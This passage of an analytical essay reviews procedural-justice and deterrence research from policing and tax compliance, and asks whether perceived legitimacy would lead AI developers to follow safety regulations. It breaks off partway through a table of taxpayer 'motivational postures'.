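# Whether Perceived Legitimacy Makes AI Developers Comply with Safety Rules

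## What does it mean to say that legitimacy drives compliance?

People subject to an authority perceive it as legitimate when they believe that it is entitled to make decisions and that they ought to obey it. Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority makes and applies its rules, rather than of what it decides. Since the 1980s, a group of social psychologists, most notably Tom Tyler of Yale Law School, has argued that procedural justice produces perceived legitimacy, and that legitimacy leads people to follow rules they could profitably break. Much of the evidence comes from asking ordinary people about police officers and judges, so the theory may not apply to the companies and programmers who build artificial intelligence, or to the safety rules they now face.

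Suppose an AI developer is ready to release a model, but a safety rule requires it to finish a set of tests for dangerous capabilities first. The tests need three more weeks, and the delay would cost the company about $10 million in lost sales. The fine for skipping the tests is $1 million, and the company's lawyers estimate a one-in-five chance that the regulator would find out and collect it.

### The deterrence account

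Deterrence is compliance produced by the expected cost of being caught and punished. Its standard economic statement comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, who assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield in other activities. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else and merely face different costs and benefits. For a company that cares only about the average sum of money at stake, the theory reduces to one inequality. The company complies when

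p × F > G

where p is the probability of the penalty, F its size and G the gain from breaking the rule. For the imaginary developer, p × F is $200,000 and G is $10 million, so it skips the tests and releases on time. Certain detection would not change its mind, since it would then pay $1 million to gain $10 million. With detection at one in five, only a fine above $50 million (G divided by p) would.

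The inequality makes a definite prediction only if F is limited to losses that other people impose on the developer. If F also includes the developer's own guilt, any act of obedience fits the inequality, so it predicts nothing.

Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, accept that swift and certain punishment deters, but argue that police forces cannot keep enough officers watching one place or one offence for long, and that the threat fades when the officers move on. They see better prospects for deterrence where someone else keeps independent records, as employers do of wages, or where the authority has a small group of known people to watch, such as offenders on probation. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a small and well-known group, unlike the many people who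 download a published model and modify it at home. If the difficulty of monitoring is what limits deterrence, a regulator needs legitimacy more with these hobbyists than with frontier developers.

### Tyler's account

The rival theory gives the developer a reason to wait that does not appear in the inequality. It works in four steps.

1. The regulator makes and applies the testing rule fairly, and the developer sees it do so.
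2. The developer's managers come to believe that the regulator is entitled to set such rules.
3. That belief makes them feel obliged to follow this rule, whether or not they like it.
4. They run the tests and miss the release date, although the expected fine was far too small to make them.

The outcome is willing compliance, which means following a rule when the expected penalty alone would not make it worthwhile. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe much the same chain for public health law, although they count the felt obligation as part of legitimacy, together with trust and confidence in the authority. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguish feeling obliged, which they call value-based legitimacy, from actually complying, which they call behavioural legitimacy. This distinction matters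 because a manager can sincerely feel bound by a rule and still give in to the sales department. Their data, from interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries, covered willingness to obey the police, the courts and the tax department, so they can show who feels obliged but not whether those people comply.

Levi and colleagues say legitimacy depends on the government's trustworthiness as well as on fair procedure. People judge trustworthiness by the leaders' motives, the government's competence and what it delivers. An AI regulator with fair procedures would still lack trustworthiness if its staff could not understand a test report.

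The theory goes beyond common sense by giving more weight to process than to results. In a study that Tyler and Mentovich describe, people who telephoned the police for help judged them mainly by how fairly officers had handled the request, even though about 30 per cent of the callers' problems went unsolved. Tyler (2001), in *Trust and Law-Abidingness*, explains this by trust in motives. Members of the public cannot follow officers around or check a judge's reading of the law, so they look for signs of good faith. A large AI company employs lawyers and policy staff who can check a regulator's reasoning, so it may rely less on such signs than members of the public do. Experiments are needed to establish whether fair treatment causes the obedience associated with it.

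### The elements of a fair procedure

Most lists of what makes a procedure fair derive from six criteria proposed by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) discusses them alongside John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's work on courtroom disputes. Leventhal's sixth criterion was "ethicality", meaning that the process meets general standards of fairness and morality. Later accounts, including Tyler and Mentovich's, emphasize respectful treatment, and the list below puts respect sixth. The examples are invented.

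| Element | What it asks of the authority | Example for an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | To hear those affected before deciding | The regulator circulates a draft incident-report form and answers developers' comments in public |
| Consistency | To treat like cases alike, across people and over time | A start-up and an established laboratory whose models score the same on a biological-weapons test face the same duties |
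| Impartiality | To keep favouritism and outside interests out of the decision | The official who reviews a company's safety plan owns no shares in a competitor |
| Accuracy | To decide on good information | The regulator reruns a disputed test before it declares a model dangerous |
| Correctability | To provide a way of reversing mistakes | A developer can appeal against a "high-risk" label and get an answer before its planned release date |
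| Respect | To treat people politely and honour their rights | Inspectors explain what they want to see and protect the trade secrets they come across |

People can have a voice in a decision without having a veto over it. Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over how evidence is presented from control over the final decision, and the later studies that Tyler cites found that the chance to present evidence mattered more. In one of them, control over the decision did not matter. If that holds for companies, a regulator can listen to developers, rule against them and still gain legitimacy.

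The elements can conflict. In Tyler's example, a judge who fits each punishment to the offender must be free to give different sentences for the same crime, which looks inconsistent. AI rules have the same problem. A duty that starts at a fixed amount of computing power treats every developer alike but will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A case-by-case assessment could be more accurate, but each developer would wonder whether its rival got a more lenient assessor.

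People also weigh the elements differently from one setting to another. Four earlier studies had found that consistency was the main criterion. Tyler then analysed interviews with 652 Chicago residents about their own dealings with police and courts, and found that seven judgments independently contributed to their sense of fairness, including the authorities' honesty, their effort to be fair and the chance to correct errors. Consistency was not one of the seven. One plausible reason is that a driver seldom knows how the officer treated other drivers. AI companies watch their competitors closely, so consistency may matter more to them than it did to the Chicago residents.

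According to this theory, fairness affects compliance only if people notice it. The Regulatory Review's *Creating Trusted Regulatory Policy*, by the psychologist Allan Lind and the OECD economist Christiane Arndt-Bascle, cites an OECD survey of 34 countries and the European Commission. Most of the countries required public consultation on new rules, but regulators responded directly to the people who commented in only a minority. In the others, people could comment but got no sign that anyone had listened.

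### Why fair treatment would matter to anyone

The psychologists' answer is that people infer their social standing from the procedures applied to them. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) describe a "group-value model" in which people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to and judge their rank by how the group's authorities treat them. They consider whether the authorities have benevolent motives, act neutrally and show them the dignity due to a full member. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), a fair procedure reassures people that the group will neither exclude them nor relegate them to second-class status.

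Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment that gives the idea some support. An experimenter wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater treated undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, disrespectfully. The students' self-esteem fell only when the experimenter wore the Berkeley sweater. Tyler and Mentovich conclude that procedural justice will have weaker effects, or none, when people do not see the authority as representing a group they belong to.

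A more self-interested explanation is that people value fair procedures for the outcomes they expect. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* contrasts the account based on standing with one in which people expect fair procedures to find the truth and punish justly. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* drew on respondents in El Salvador and the United States to test whether trust, neutrality and standing matter partly because of what people expect to receive. In the Salvadoran study they did, and they also affected people's sense of belonging.

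These explanations have different implications for AI rules. If fair procedure encourages compliance by affirming people's standing in a group, it would have to influence a company's managers and engineers, since the company itself has no self-esteem. It could have little effect on a programmer in Paris or Shenzhen, who may not regard a regulator in California as an authority of any group they belong to. If fair procedure encourages compliance because people expect it to produce better results, even a company has reason to prefer a regulator that hears evidence and corrects its mistakes, but it would support that regulator only while the results remained good.

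### Telling legitimacy apart from other motives

A developer may follow a safety rule because it accepts the regulator's right to decide. It may also agree with the rule, profit from following it, already do what it requires out of habit, or fear bad publicity. Suppose a rule requires companies to publish a summary of their safety tests with each new model. One company has done so for years. Its engineers think it good practice, its business customers ask for the document, journalists would notice if it were missing, and its managers accept the regulator's right to decide. Any of these five motives could lead the company to publish, so publication alone doesn't show whether legitimacy made a difference.

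Suppose the regulator orders the same company to hold a model back for two weeks while officials examine it. The engineers think the examination is worthless. The delay will lose the company a large contract, and the fine for ignoring the order is trivial. The company has always released models as soon as its own tests were done, and no outsider would learn that it had ignored the order. Agreement, self-interest, habit and fear of publicity therefore give it no reason to wait. If it waits because its managers took part in the consultation, saw rivals receive the same order and believe the decision was the regulator's to make, then legitimacy explains its compliance. Cases this clear are rare, and most evidence about AI companies is more like the example of the published summary.

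Greenberg (2016), in *How to Explain Things with Force*, reviews the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's argument that confusion has led scholars to overestimate how many people obey the law simply because it is the law. Many people, for example, refrain from murder without thinking about the law against it. Schauer counts an act as obedience only if it depends on neither the content of the law nor the threat of sanctions. Schauer (2010), in *When and How (If at All) Does Law Constrain Official Action?*, hypothesized that even public officials rarely obey the law in this sense, and that they seldom suffer politically for illegal acts whose results their constituents like. A company that breaks a safety rule to release a product early is in a similar position if its customers like the result.

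Tyler (2016) replies in *Understanding the Force of Law* that obeying the law because it is the law means feeling obliged to obey a legitimate authority, and that surveys can separate this motive from others. In the Chicago study, interviewers asked people how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. They also asked whether each act was wrong, whether others would disapprove, how likely punishment was, and whether one ought to obey the law. Tyler reports how strongly each of these beliefs was associated with compliance, after controlling for the others, as a standardised coefficient, where zero means no association. The coefficient was 0.33 for believing the act wrong and 0.11 for feeling obliged to obey. The coefficients for disapproval (0.08) and the risk of punishment (0.02) were not statistically significant. A national survey in 2012 produced the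 same order, with 0.18 for morality and 0.10 for obligation.

Compliance was more strongly correlated with legitimacy than with fear of punishment, and most strongly with agreement with the rule. These correlations rely on self-reports, and people are not frank about crime. Tyler and Mentovich note that all 1,575 respondents in the first wave of the Chicago study said they had never shoplifted. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a regulator would gain more by convincing developers that a test is worth running than by convincing them that the regulator has the right to require it.

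Tyler argues that an authority has little control over people's morals but a good deal over its own legitimacy, and that legitimacy still works when people think a rule is mistaken. As a rough check, he compared offences that nearly everyone condemns with speeding and littering. Perceived risk was more closely correlated with behaviour for speeding and littering (0.16 in absolute value, against 0.07), while legitimacy was about equally correlated with behaviour in both groups (0.16 and 0.14). The comparison is weaker than it looks because 91 per cent of respondents thought littering wrong, almost the same as the 92 per cent for buying stolen goods, which Tyler placed in the condemned group. Only speeding, at 72 per cent, was clearly less condemned.

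Survey questions that ask whether people feel obliged to obey may also fail to measure legitimacy. The criminologist Justice Tankebe, in remarks reported by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2015), suggested that people may say they feel obliged to obey out of fear or "dull compulsion". An AI company's compliance officer who tells a researcher "we have to follow it" could be expressing either of these, or a belief that the rule is legitimate.

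### Legitimate to whom?

In Tyler's surveys the regulated and the public are the same people, since almost everyone drives, parks and shops. Under AI rules, a few companies carry the duties, and everyone else bears the risks or enjoys the protection. Bottoms and Tankebe treat legitimacy as a dialogue in which power-holders make claims and audiences respond, and an AI regulator has at least two audiences, developers and the public. If it drafted a rule in private with five laboratories, it could win their respect but lead voters to think it serves the laboratories. If it answered public anger with a rule that developers had no chance to comment on, it could lose the developers' respect. The two audiences also affect each other. *The anatomy of police legitimacy* adds to the dialogue model that the claims of the police depend on authorisation and endorsement by others, and a company may take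 a regulator more seriously when legislators and the public clearly support it. However, the theory that legitimacy drives compliance depends on what the developer believes, which polls showing that the public wants strict AI laws do not measure.

### Which rules, and which developers

The rules come from different kinds of authority. Voluntary commitments are public promises by companies that carry no specific legal penalty. Transparency statutes, such as California's SB 53, require large developers to publish their plans for limiting severe risks, and the European Union's code of practice covers similar ground. Licence terms are conditions set by a private firm on the use of its open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Democracy, Law, Compliance* (2017) argues against any general theory of obedience, because different actors in different settings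 obey different laws for different reasons. This is true of AI developers. A company consults its lawyers and budget, and can estimate the fine. Its employees have professional standards and a conscience, and may consider a rule binding that their employer treats as a cost. An open-source developer working alone may have had no say in the rule, has little to fear from inspection, and may not accept that the firm that issued the licence has any right to decide what others do with a file on their own computers.

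## Does fair treatment cause people to obey the law?

Tyler based the case for the theory on the Chicago study, in which interviewers telephoned 1,575 residents in 1984 and questioned 804 of them again a year later. They asked about lawbreaking, punishment, obligation, and what had happened in any recent dealings with the police or courts. With two rounds of answers, Tyler could see whether people who had a bad experience during the year came to think less of the authorities, and whether those who thought less of them broke more laws. Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, concluded that people comply more because they believe legal authorities are legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment.

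People's sense of obligation to obey the law was only weakly linked to compliance, though the link was stronger than the one with perceived risk of punishment. This doesn't show that Chicago could have managed without penalties, because everyone in the sample lived under much the same enforcement. The study compared people who differed in how likely they thought punishment was, and it included no city without penalties.

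In *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020) point out a complication in Tyler's early work, which also found that people's existing opinion of the police and judges influenced how fair they later thought their own treatment was.

### Nagin and Telep's challenge

In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that researchers had not plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people obey the law. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the newer studies and came to much the same view. They don't dispute that people who think the police fair also tend to think them legitimate and to keep the law. They dispute that this reflects a chain of causes that a police chief could set in motion. The chain has four links:

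1. A policy, such as a training course, makes officers treat people more fairly.
2. The people they deal with notice the difference.
3. Those people come to see the police as more legitimate.
4. They therefore break fewer laws.

Most of the evidence came from surveys that asked about fairness, legitimacy and compliance at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Suppose an officer stops two drivers, Ana and Ben, and says the same words to both. Ana already trusts the police and takes "Where are you heading?" as small talk, while Ben distrusts them and hears an accusation. A week later, Ana says in a survey that the officer was fair and that the police deserve to be obeyed, and Ben denies both. Their answers about fairness and legitimacy match perfectly, although the officer treated them identically. Their opinions of the police produced their judgements of the stop, whereas the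 theory assumes that people's judgements of how they were treated shape their opinions of the police.

Suppose that Ana also has a mortgage and a job she would lose if a court convicted her. Nagin and Telep suggest that people with such a stake in conventional life see the authorities as fairer and more legitimate, and the same stake gives Ana a reason to obey the law. This stake is a third cause, which a more courteous officer would not change. A survey of AI companies would have the same problem. A company whose models already pass the required tests has reason to call the regulator fair, and it will comply whether or not it believes that.

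Nagin and Telep object to more than the shortage of randomised experiments. They think family, community, culture and history shape a person's view of the police over a lifetime, so a few encounters with officers are unlikely to change it much. They are most sceptical about crimes such as robbery, because the laws against them have a lasting legitimacy that does not depend on how the police treat people. This part of their argument applies less to AI safety rules, because few people grow up with a conviction about how long a company should test a model before releasing it. However, the Chicago figures give little support for distinguishing between rules in this way, since legitimacy was about as closely correlated with compliance for widely condemned offences as for speeding and littering.

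### Opinions of the officer

People think better of an officer who behaves fairly, which is the best-supported effect of fair treatment and also the most modest. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner et al., 2019) studied 393 young people from New Hampshire, with an average age of about 18, who had answered surveys about the police and their own lawbreaking up to three years before. Each read a short fictional scene in which a teenager named Edward asks an officer for a permit to play music in a park. The officer always refuses, but listens to Edward's reasons first in some versions and cuts him off in others. The versions also differ in whether the police always enforce the rule or gave Edward's friend a permit because the friend's parents were friends with an officer.

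Readers saw the officer as fairer when the officer listened to Edward (a standardised coefficient of about 0.48) and when the police enforced the rule impartially (0.39). Both changes also made the officer seem more legitimate, by about 0.27 and 0.21. Because the experiment varied only the officer's conduct, Ana and Ben's problem cannot explain these results. The results also support the claim that an authority can say no to someone and still gain legitimacy.

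Trinkner et al. used the earlier surveys to check directly for reverse causation. Participants' general opinion of the police did not predict how fair they thought this officer was, whether they had given that opinion one month or 31 months earlier. It did predict how legitimate they thought the officer was (0.16 to 0.24). Participants who had reported more lawbreaking judged the officer less fair in two of the three comparisons. The exception was the middle survey, and the only obvious explanation is its smaller sample.

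The unfairness in the story about Edward is obvious, though, since almost anyone would call it unfair to give permits to the children of an officer's friends. When the signs are weaker, people's prior opinions may also matter. *General Views and Encounter-Specific Information* (2026) found that both prior opinions and the officer's conduct affected how fair an encounter seemed, and that prior opinions counted for less as the officer gave more signs of fairness. Those signs had the most effect on people who started with a low opinion of the police. If companies react the same way, an AI regulator has the most to gain from visible fairness towards the developers who trust it least.

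Roadside trials use real officers instead of a story, and their results are less consistent. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, reports a trial in Queensland that randomly divided 60 breath-testing operations between the usual procedure and a fairer one. In the usual procedure, officers spent about 20 seconds with each driver and said little beyond how to blow into the breathalyser. In the fairer one, officers talked about road deaths, explained that they had stopped drivers at random, asked for ideas about police priorities and thanked people for their time. Drivers who had this longer conversation thought better of the encounter and of the police in general.

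Police Scotland tried something similar during a road-safety campaign in December 2013, and also gave each driver a leaflet. Drivers found these stops less fair and less satisfactory than ordinary ones, and their general trust in the police and belief in police legitimacy did not measurably change. Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, attributes this to a failure of implementation. That may well be right, but a regulator that orders its inspectors to act fairly could fail in the same way.

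The newest trial took place in Atlantic County, New Jersey. For 20 months, officers who pulled over a speeding driver drew a card that assigned them to conduct the stop as usual or follow a new protocol. Under the protocol, they invited a two-way conversation, used crash statistics and maps to explain why they were there, and gave the driver access to the body-camera footage. *Enhancing Procedural Justness of Encounters Through Substantiation (EPJETS)* (Sahin, Caplan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,423 stops, after which 55 per cent of the drivers completed a survey. The protocol raised trust in the police, the perceived legitimacy of the stop and the felt obligation to obey by roughly 0.2 standard deviations each. On a five-point scale, obligation averaged 4.43 with the protocol and 4.31 without it.

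Most drivers already felt obliged to obey, so there was little room for improvement. The trial also cannot separate the effect of courtesy from that of the maps or the footage. This matters for AI regulation because a regulator's published reasons for a restriction are more like the crash maps than an officer's courtesy.

### Opinions of the police as an institution

It is much less certain that fair treatment changes what people think of an authority as a whole. The two are clearly correlated. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) combined 123 studies with 200,966 participants and found that people who thought the police were fair also tended to think they were legitimate. But if Ana and Ben's problem affects every survey, combining 123 of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

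Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can provide better evidence. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith used interviews conducted every six months with 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. They compared each person with his or her own average, which removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as race or upbringing. They could then test whether a person who rated the police as fairer than usual in one interview also rated them as more legitimate than usual six months later.

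Before this adjustment, every correlation between earlier fairness and later legitimacy was positive and significant. Afterwards, only two of the twelve estimated effects were significant in the direction the theory predicts, and a third was significant but negative. With twelve independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is nearly one in two, so two significant results are weak evidence for the theory. The evidence for reverse causation was no stronger, with one significant effect out of twelve. Most of the original association came from stable differences between people and the tendency of each person's opinion of the police to persist from one interview to the next.

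This is strong evidence against treating the survey correlations as causal, but weaker evidence against the theory. Most participants had no further contact with the police in later rounds, so Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith relied on questions about how the police treated other people. They could have missed an effect of the participants' own treatment, or one that faded within six months.

A more recent panel study, however, had a similar result. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) analysed three rounds of interviews with 617 people, mostly from high-crime streets in Baltimore, and found little sign that perceptions of police fairness affected how obliged people later felt to obey. Instead, people who felt more obliged to obey in the second round judged the police fairer in the third.

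The experiments and the panel studies are consistent with each other. A driver can respect how an officer handled a stop without changing their view of the police. Similarly, a well-run inspection could persuade an AI company that the inspector was fair without persuading it that the agency has the right to regulate models.

### Cooperation during an encounter

When an officer asks a driver to step out of the car, nearly everyone obeys, which makes it hard to show that fairness increases compliance. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) gave each of 2,003 American adults one of twelve versions of a traffic stop. Better treatment made them see the officer as more legitimate but did not affect whether they said they would comply. The working paper, *Evaluating the causal mechanisms to police legitimacy and compliance* (2024), reports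 that when asked to explain their answers in their own words, a number of respondents said they would do as the officer asked even if they disagreed, because they feared that the situation would escalate and they might get hurt.

*Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) repeated the experiment and found a different motive. Respondents said they would comply with and trust the police because society expects it, and not necessarily because of anything the officer did. The study also exposed a weakness in the vignette method. The researchers asked about details the vignettes left open, and the answers showed that changing the officer's manner also changed how readers imagined the rest of the scene. For example, a reader who is told that an officer was rude might picture a rougher neighbourhood, which would then account for part of the effect.

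Pósch's results are more favourable to the theory. Pósch applied mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate belief, to the Scottish trial and five online experiments with British and American participants. Fair treatment affected people's compliance with the law through their sense of a duty to obey. It affected their willingness to cooperate with the police, such as by helping an investigation, through their belief that the police share their sense of right and wrong. Accepting an authority's right to decide and agreeing with its values seem to lead to different behaviour. Developers who accept an AI regulator's authority might submit test reports on time, but volunteer news of a near miss only if they also share its aims.

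Mediation analysis can also mislead because an experimenter can randomly assign people to fair or unfair treatment, but not to a sense of duty. If conscientious people both feel more duty and break fewer laws, some of the apparent effect of duty comes from conscientiousness. For this reason, one of Pósch's experiments tried to manipulate the intermediate belief itself.

Pósch also tested why fair treatment works, and found that it works by giving people a sense of personal power, not by strengthening their identification with a group. This is some evidence against the group-value model. Chan and colleagues found that social identity does explain part of the association, but their data were correlational. If Pósch is right, fair procedure could appeal even to a foreign programmer who feels no tie to the regulator's country, as long as taking part gives the programmer some influence.

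### Later lawbreaking

The claim that matters most for AI rules is that fair treatment changes how people behave when the authority is no longer present. This claim has the least support, because few trials have followed people long enough to test it. The Queensland drivers, for example, answered questions about drink-driving, but nobody checked whether they later drove drunk.

The most informative trial, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), measured crime itself on 120 high-crime residential blocks in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. It randomly assigned half the blocks to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice, and the other half to officers with only a half-day course on patrolling high-crime areas. The 28 officers patrolled their assigned blocks for nine months in each city. Observers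 who did not know which officers had taken the longer course rode along on 129 shifts.

| Outcome | Source of the data | Blocks or officers with the longer training, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Fair behaviour by officers | Ride-along observers | 0.39 standard deviations higher |
| Disrespect by officers | Ride-along observers | 0.51 standard deviations lower |
| Arrests | Police records | More than 60% fewer |
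| Belief that police harass people on the block | Household survey | 0.47 standard deviations lower |
| Belief that police use too much force | Household survey | 0.34 standard deviations lower |
| Perceived fairness of the police | Household survey | No significant difference |
| Perceived legitimacy of the police | Household survey | No significant difference |
| Crime incidents | Police records | 14% lower |
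| Residents' calls about crime | Call records | 9% lower, not significant |

Crime fell where the officers behaved more fairly, but residents did not come to see the police as more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues say this does not support the theory's account of how fair policing works. They suggest that the effect may have been hidden because untrained officers still did about half of the policing on the blocks. The trial may also have missed a real effect because it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. The whole benefit of the Atlantic County protocol was about that size, and it was measured among drivers who had just met the officer.

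The fall in crime is uncertain. Officers who make fewer arrests may also write fewer crime reports, which would lower recorded crime even if behaviour didn't change. However, Weisburd and colleagues note that the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers in both groups made few arrests. In the six months after the trial, the difference shrank to 10 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

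People on parole or probation are closer to the position of a frontier developer, because they deal with the same authority repeatedly. *Procedural justice, legal cynicism, and recidivism* (2026) followed them over time. Those who thought their supervising officer was fair were less cynical about the law, and less cynical people were less likely to reoffend. The study controlled for demographics and criminal history but did not randomise how officers behaved, so the pattern may arise because people who have already decided to stay out of trouble get on better with their officers.

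### Tyler's replies

Tyler largely agreed with Nagin and Telep that there had been too few experiments on policing, as Trinkner et al. note, but he disagreed about how much this mattered. Experiments in workplaces and courtrooms had already supported the theory, and Tyler saw no reason to ignore them just because the authority was a police officer. This reply helps the case for applying the theory to AI, since a regulator that takes evidence from companies and issues decisions is more like a court than a traffic patrol.

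He also argued that nobody should expect one meeting with an officer to overturn views formed over a lifetime. This explains why brief roadside trials produce small effects, but he thereby concedes much of what Nagin and Telep had said, because if opinions take decades to form, a training course will not change them quickly. A new AI agency may be better placed than an old police force. Developers have not had time to form a settled view of it, so its first few decisions could shape their opinion more, although they will still bring their opinions of government in general.

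Tyler argues in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* that deterrence is costly and does little to secure compliance, so fair treatment may still be the better strategy even though the evidence for it is imperfect. Nagin and Telep value fair policing for its own sake, and their 2020 review found encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes. But they want police chiefs to monitor the results and not assume that crime will fall.

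Others doubt that the policy would work in practice. In *Mirage of Police Reform*, Worden and McLean (2017) studied the police forces of Schenectady and Syracuse, New York. They expected departments to implement the policy weakly and citizens to notice little difference even where officers improved. Weisburd and colleagues showed that intensive training can change officers' behaviour, but only 14 officers across the three cities took the full course, and training a whole force would take far more work.

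Thacher (2019) argues in *The Limits of Procedural Justice* that even if the theory is entirely correct, courtesy can win acceptance for stops that the police should not be making. Chicago's police superintendent, Garry McCarthy, embraced procedural justice and told officers to explain each street stop, which he called "selling" it. Recorded stops roughly tripled during his first two years. In Milwaukee, surveys had shown that drivers' support for the police depended substantially on whether they got a ticket or had their car searched, so the department told officers to prefer warnings and avoid intrusive searches. When developers object to a rule, an AI regulator has the same choice between explaining the rule better and asking whether it demands too much.

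## Do taxpayers respond more to fair treatment or to threats?

Whether taxpayers respond more to fair treatment or to threats depends partly on how researchers measure the response. Fairness tends to have the stronger effect in studies that ask taxpayers about their attitudes, while threats tend to have the stronger effect in studies of filing and payment. Tax offices record who files and who pays, so researchers can compare what people did after fair treatment with what they did after a threat, though many tax studies still rely on questionnaires. Most police studies had to rely on what people said. Tax is also a hard test of the theory that fairness increases compliance, because a successful evader keeps the money.

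### Trust and power

In 2008 the psychologist Erich Kirchler and two colleagues proposed the "slippery slope" framework, which describes two routes to compliance. Taxpayers who trust the tax office, believing that it is benevolent and works for the common good, pay voluntarily. Those who think it is powerful, meaning able to detect and punish evasion, pay because they have to. The name comes from a graph in which compliance drops steeply as trust and power both fall.

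Suppose that 90 per cent of people pay their taxes on time in each of two countries, in one because they trust the government and in the other because they fear auditors. The framework predicts that if both governments dismissed half their auditors, revenue would fall much further in the second country. Trust in this sense only overlaps with perceived legitimacy, since someone can believe that an office means well without believing that it is entitled to decide.

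*Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2019) tested the framework on 14,509 people. Participants read about an imaginary country whose tax office was either trusted or distrusted, and either powerful or weak, and then said how they would handle their taxes there. Trust and power each increased intended compliance and reduced intended evasion. Voluntary compliance was highest when the tax office was trusted, and enforced compliance was highest when it was powerful.

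Because the experimenters varied the descriptions, participants' existing opinions of their own tax office cannot explain the result. But participants had no money at stake. They also just read that the office was trusted, so the experiment doesn't show how a real office could earn trust. In *Perceptions of trust and power are associated with tax compliance*, Kogler, Olsen and colleagues went beyond stated intentions by comparing each country's scores with estimates of its shadow economy, the business that people hide from the state. Those estimates are rough, and a rich country with good courts may have both a trusted tax office and little hidden business without one causing the other.

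It is unclear whether trust and power reinforce each other. Batrancea and colleagues found that power increased compliance less where trust was already high, but *The Effect of Perceived Deterrence on Compliance with Authorities* reports a field survey and an experiment in which fair procedures and deterrence each made the other more effective.

### The Australian scheme investors

In the 1990s about 42,000 Australians claimed more than A$4 billion in tax deductions for investing in mass-marketed schemes, such as forestry and skin-care products. The Australian Taxation Office at first accepted the claims at face value, as it does with most returns. In 1998 it decided that the investors' main purpose had been to avoid tax, cancelled deductions going back as far as six years, and demanded the unpaid tax with penalties and interest. Three and a half years later, more than half the investors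 had still not agreed to pay.

For *Procedural justice and tax compliance*, Murphy (2004) interviewed 29 people in and around the mining town of Kalgoorlie who had invested in tax schemes. Twenty-five of them had sought independent advice from an accountant, a solicitor or someone else before investing, and they thought they had done what the law expected. They found the Tax Office's letters, some of which came just before Christmas, technical and threatening, and felt accused of cheating. They also complained that the Tax Office had started looking into such schemes in 1987, let people keep investing for another decade, and then charged them interest for the years it had waited. One man was so resentful that he had begun paying tradesmen in cash so that the government would lose tax on their work too, although he had never disputed that tax.

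The interviewees' complaints about unfairness are hard to separate from the money they owed. One woman expected to owe about $10,000 and received a bill for $40,000, which would make almost anyone critical of the procedure. Murphy found the interviewees by asking community groups for the names of vocal investors, who then suggested others, so people who had quietly paid were unlikely to be included.

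Murphy (2004), in *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, tried to separate the two motives with a larger survey. A random sample of investors returned 2,292 usable questionnaires, a response rate of 43 per cent. Their trust in the Tax Office averaged 2.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.03 in an earlier survey of the general population. Whether investors thought the Tax Office's decisions were favourable to them accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in how much they resisted it, and adding trust to the analysis accounted for another 23 per cent. Trust depended mainly on whether investors thought the Tax Office was fair and neutral. The size of an investor's debt did not significantly predict trust.

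"Resistance" in this survey, however, meant an attitude rather than a refusal to pay. Murphy measured it by asking whether people agreed, for example, that taxpayers need to take a stand against the Tax Office. The questions about trust included whether the Tax Office took advantage of vulnerable people. An angry investor would give hostile answers to both sets of questions, so the two would be correlated even if anger had no effect on who paid. Murphy also concedes that investors who had refused to pay could have justified it afterwards by saying that the Tax Office had treated them badly. The police surveys have the same problem of reverse causation. A statistical model favoured the path from distrust to resistance, but the investors answered only once, so there was no way to tell which came first.

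In February 2002 the Tax Office changed its approach and offered to drop the penalties and interest for investors who had been victims of aggressive marketing and bad advice. It gave them two years to pay without further interest, and explained the offer thoroughly and respectfully. 87 per cent of investors accepted, which Murphy attributes to the Tax Office's willingness to treat them as victims rather than cheats.

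Deterrence theory predicts the same result. The offer made complying much cheaper, since penalties and interest had made up a large part of many debts. The Tax Office also told investors what refusing would mean after the outcome of one of the court cases about the schemes, which made refusing look riskier. To find out how much the respectful explanation contributed, the Tax Office would have had to send it to some investors without the discount.

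### Motivational postures

Some of the investors wanted to fight the Tax Office, while others wanted nothing more to do with it. Valerie Braithwaite, a psychologist at the Australian National University, calls such stances "motivational postures", which express how much distance people put between themselves and an authority. In *The threat of taxation*, Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart (2005) used the idea to study how taxpayers respond to a tax office that threatens them. The table lists the five postures, with invented examples from AI.

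| Posture | Attitude to the authority | What an AI company with this posture might do |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Believes in the system and feels a duty to support it | Report a worrying test result before anyone asks |
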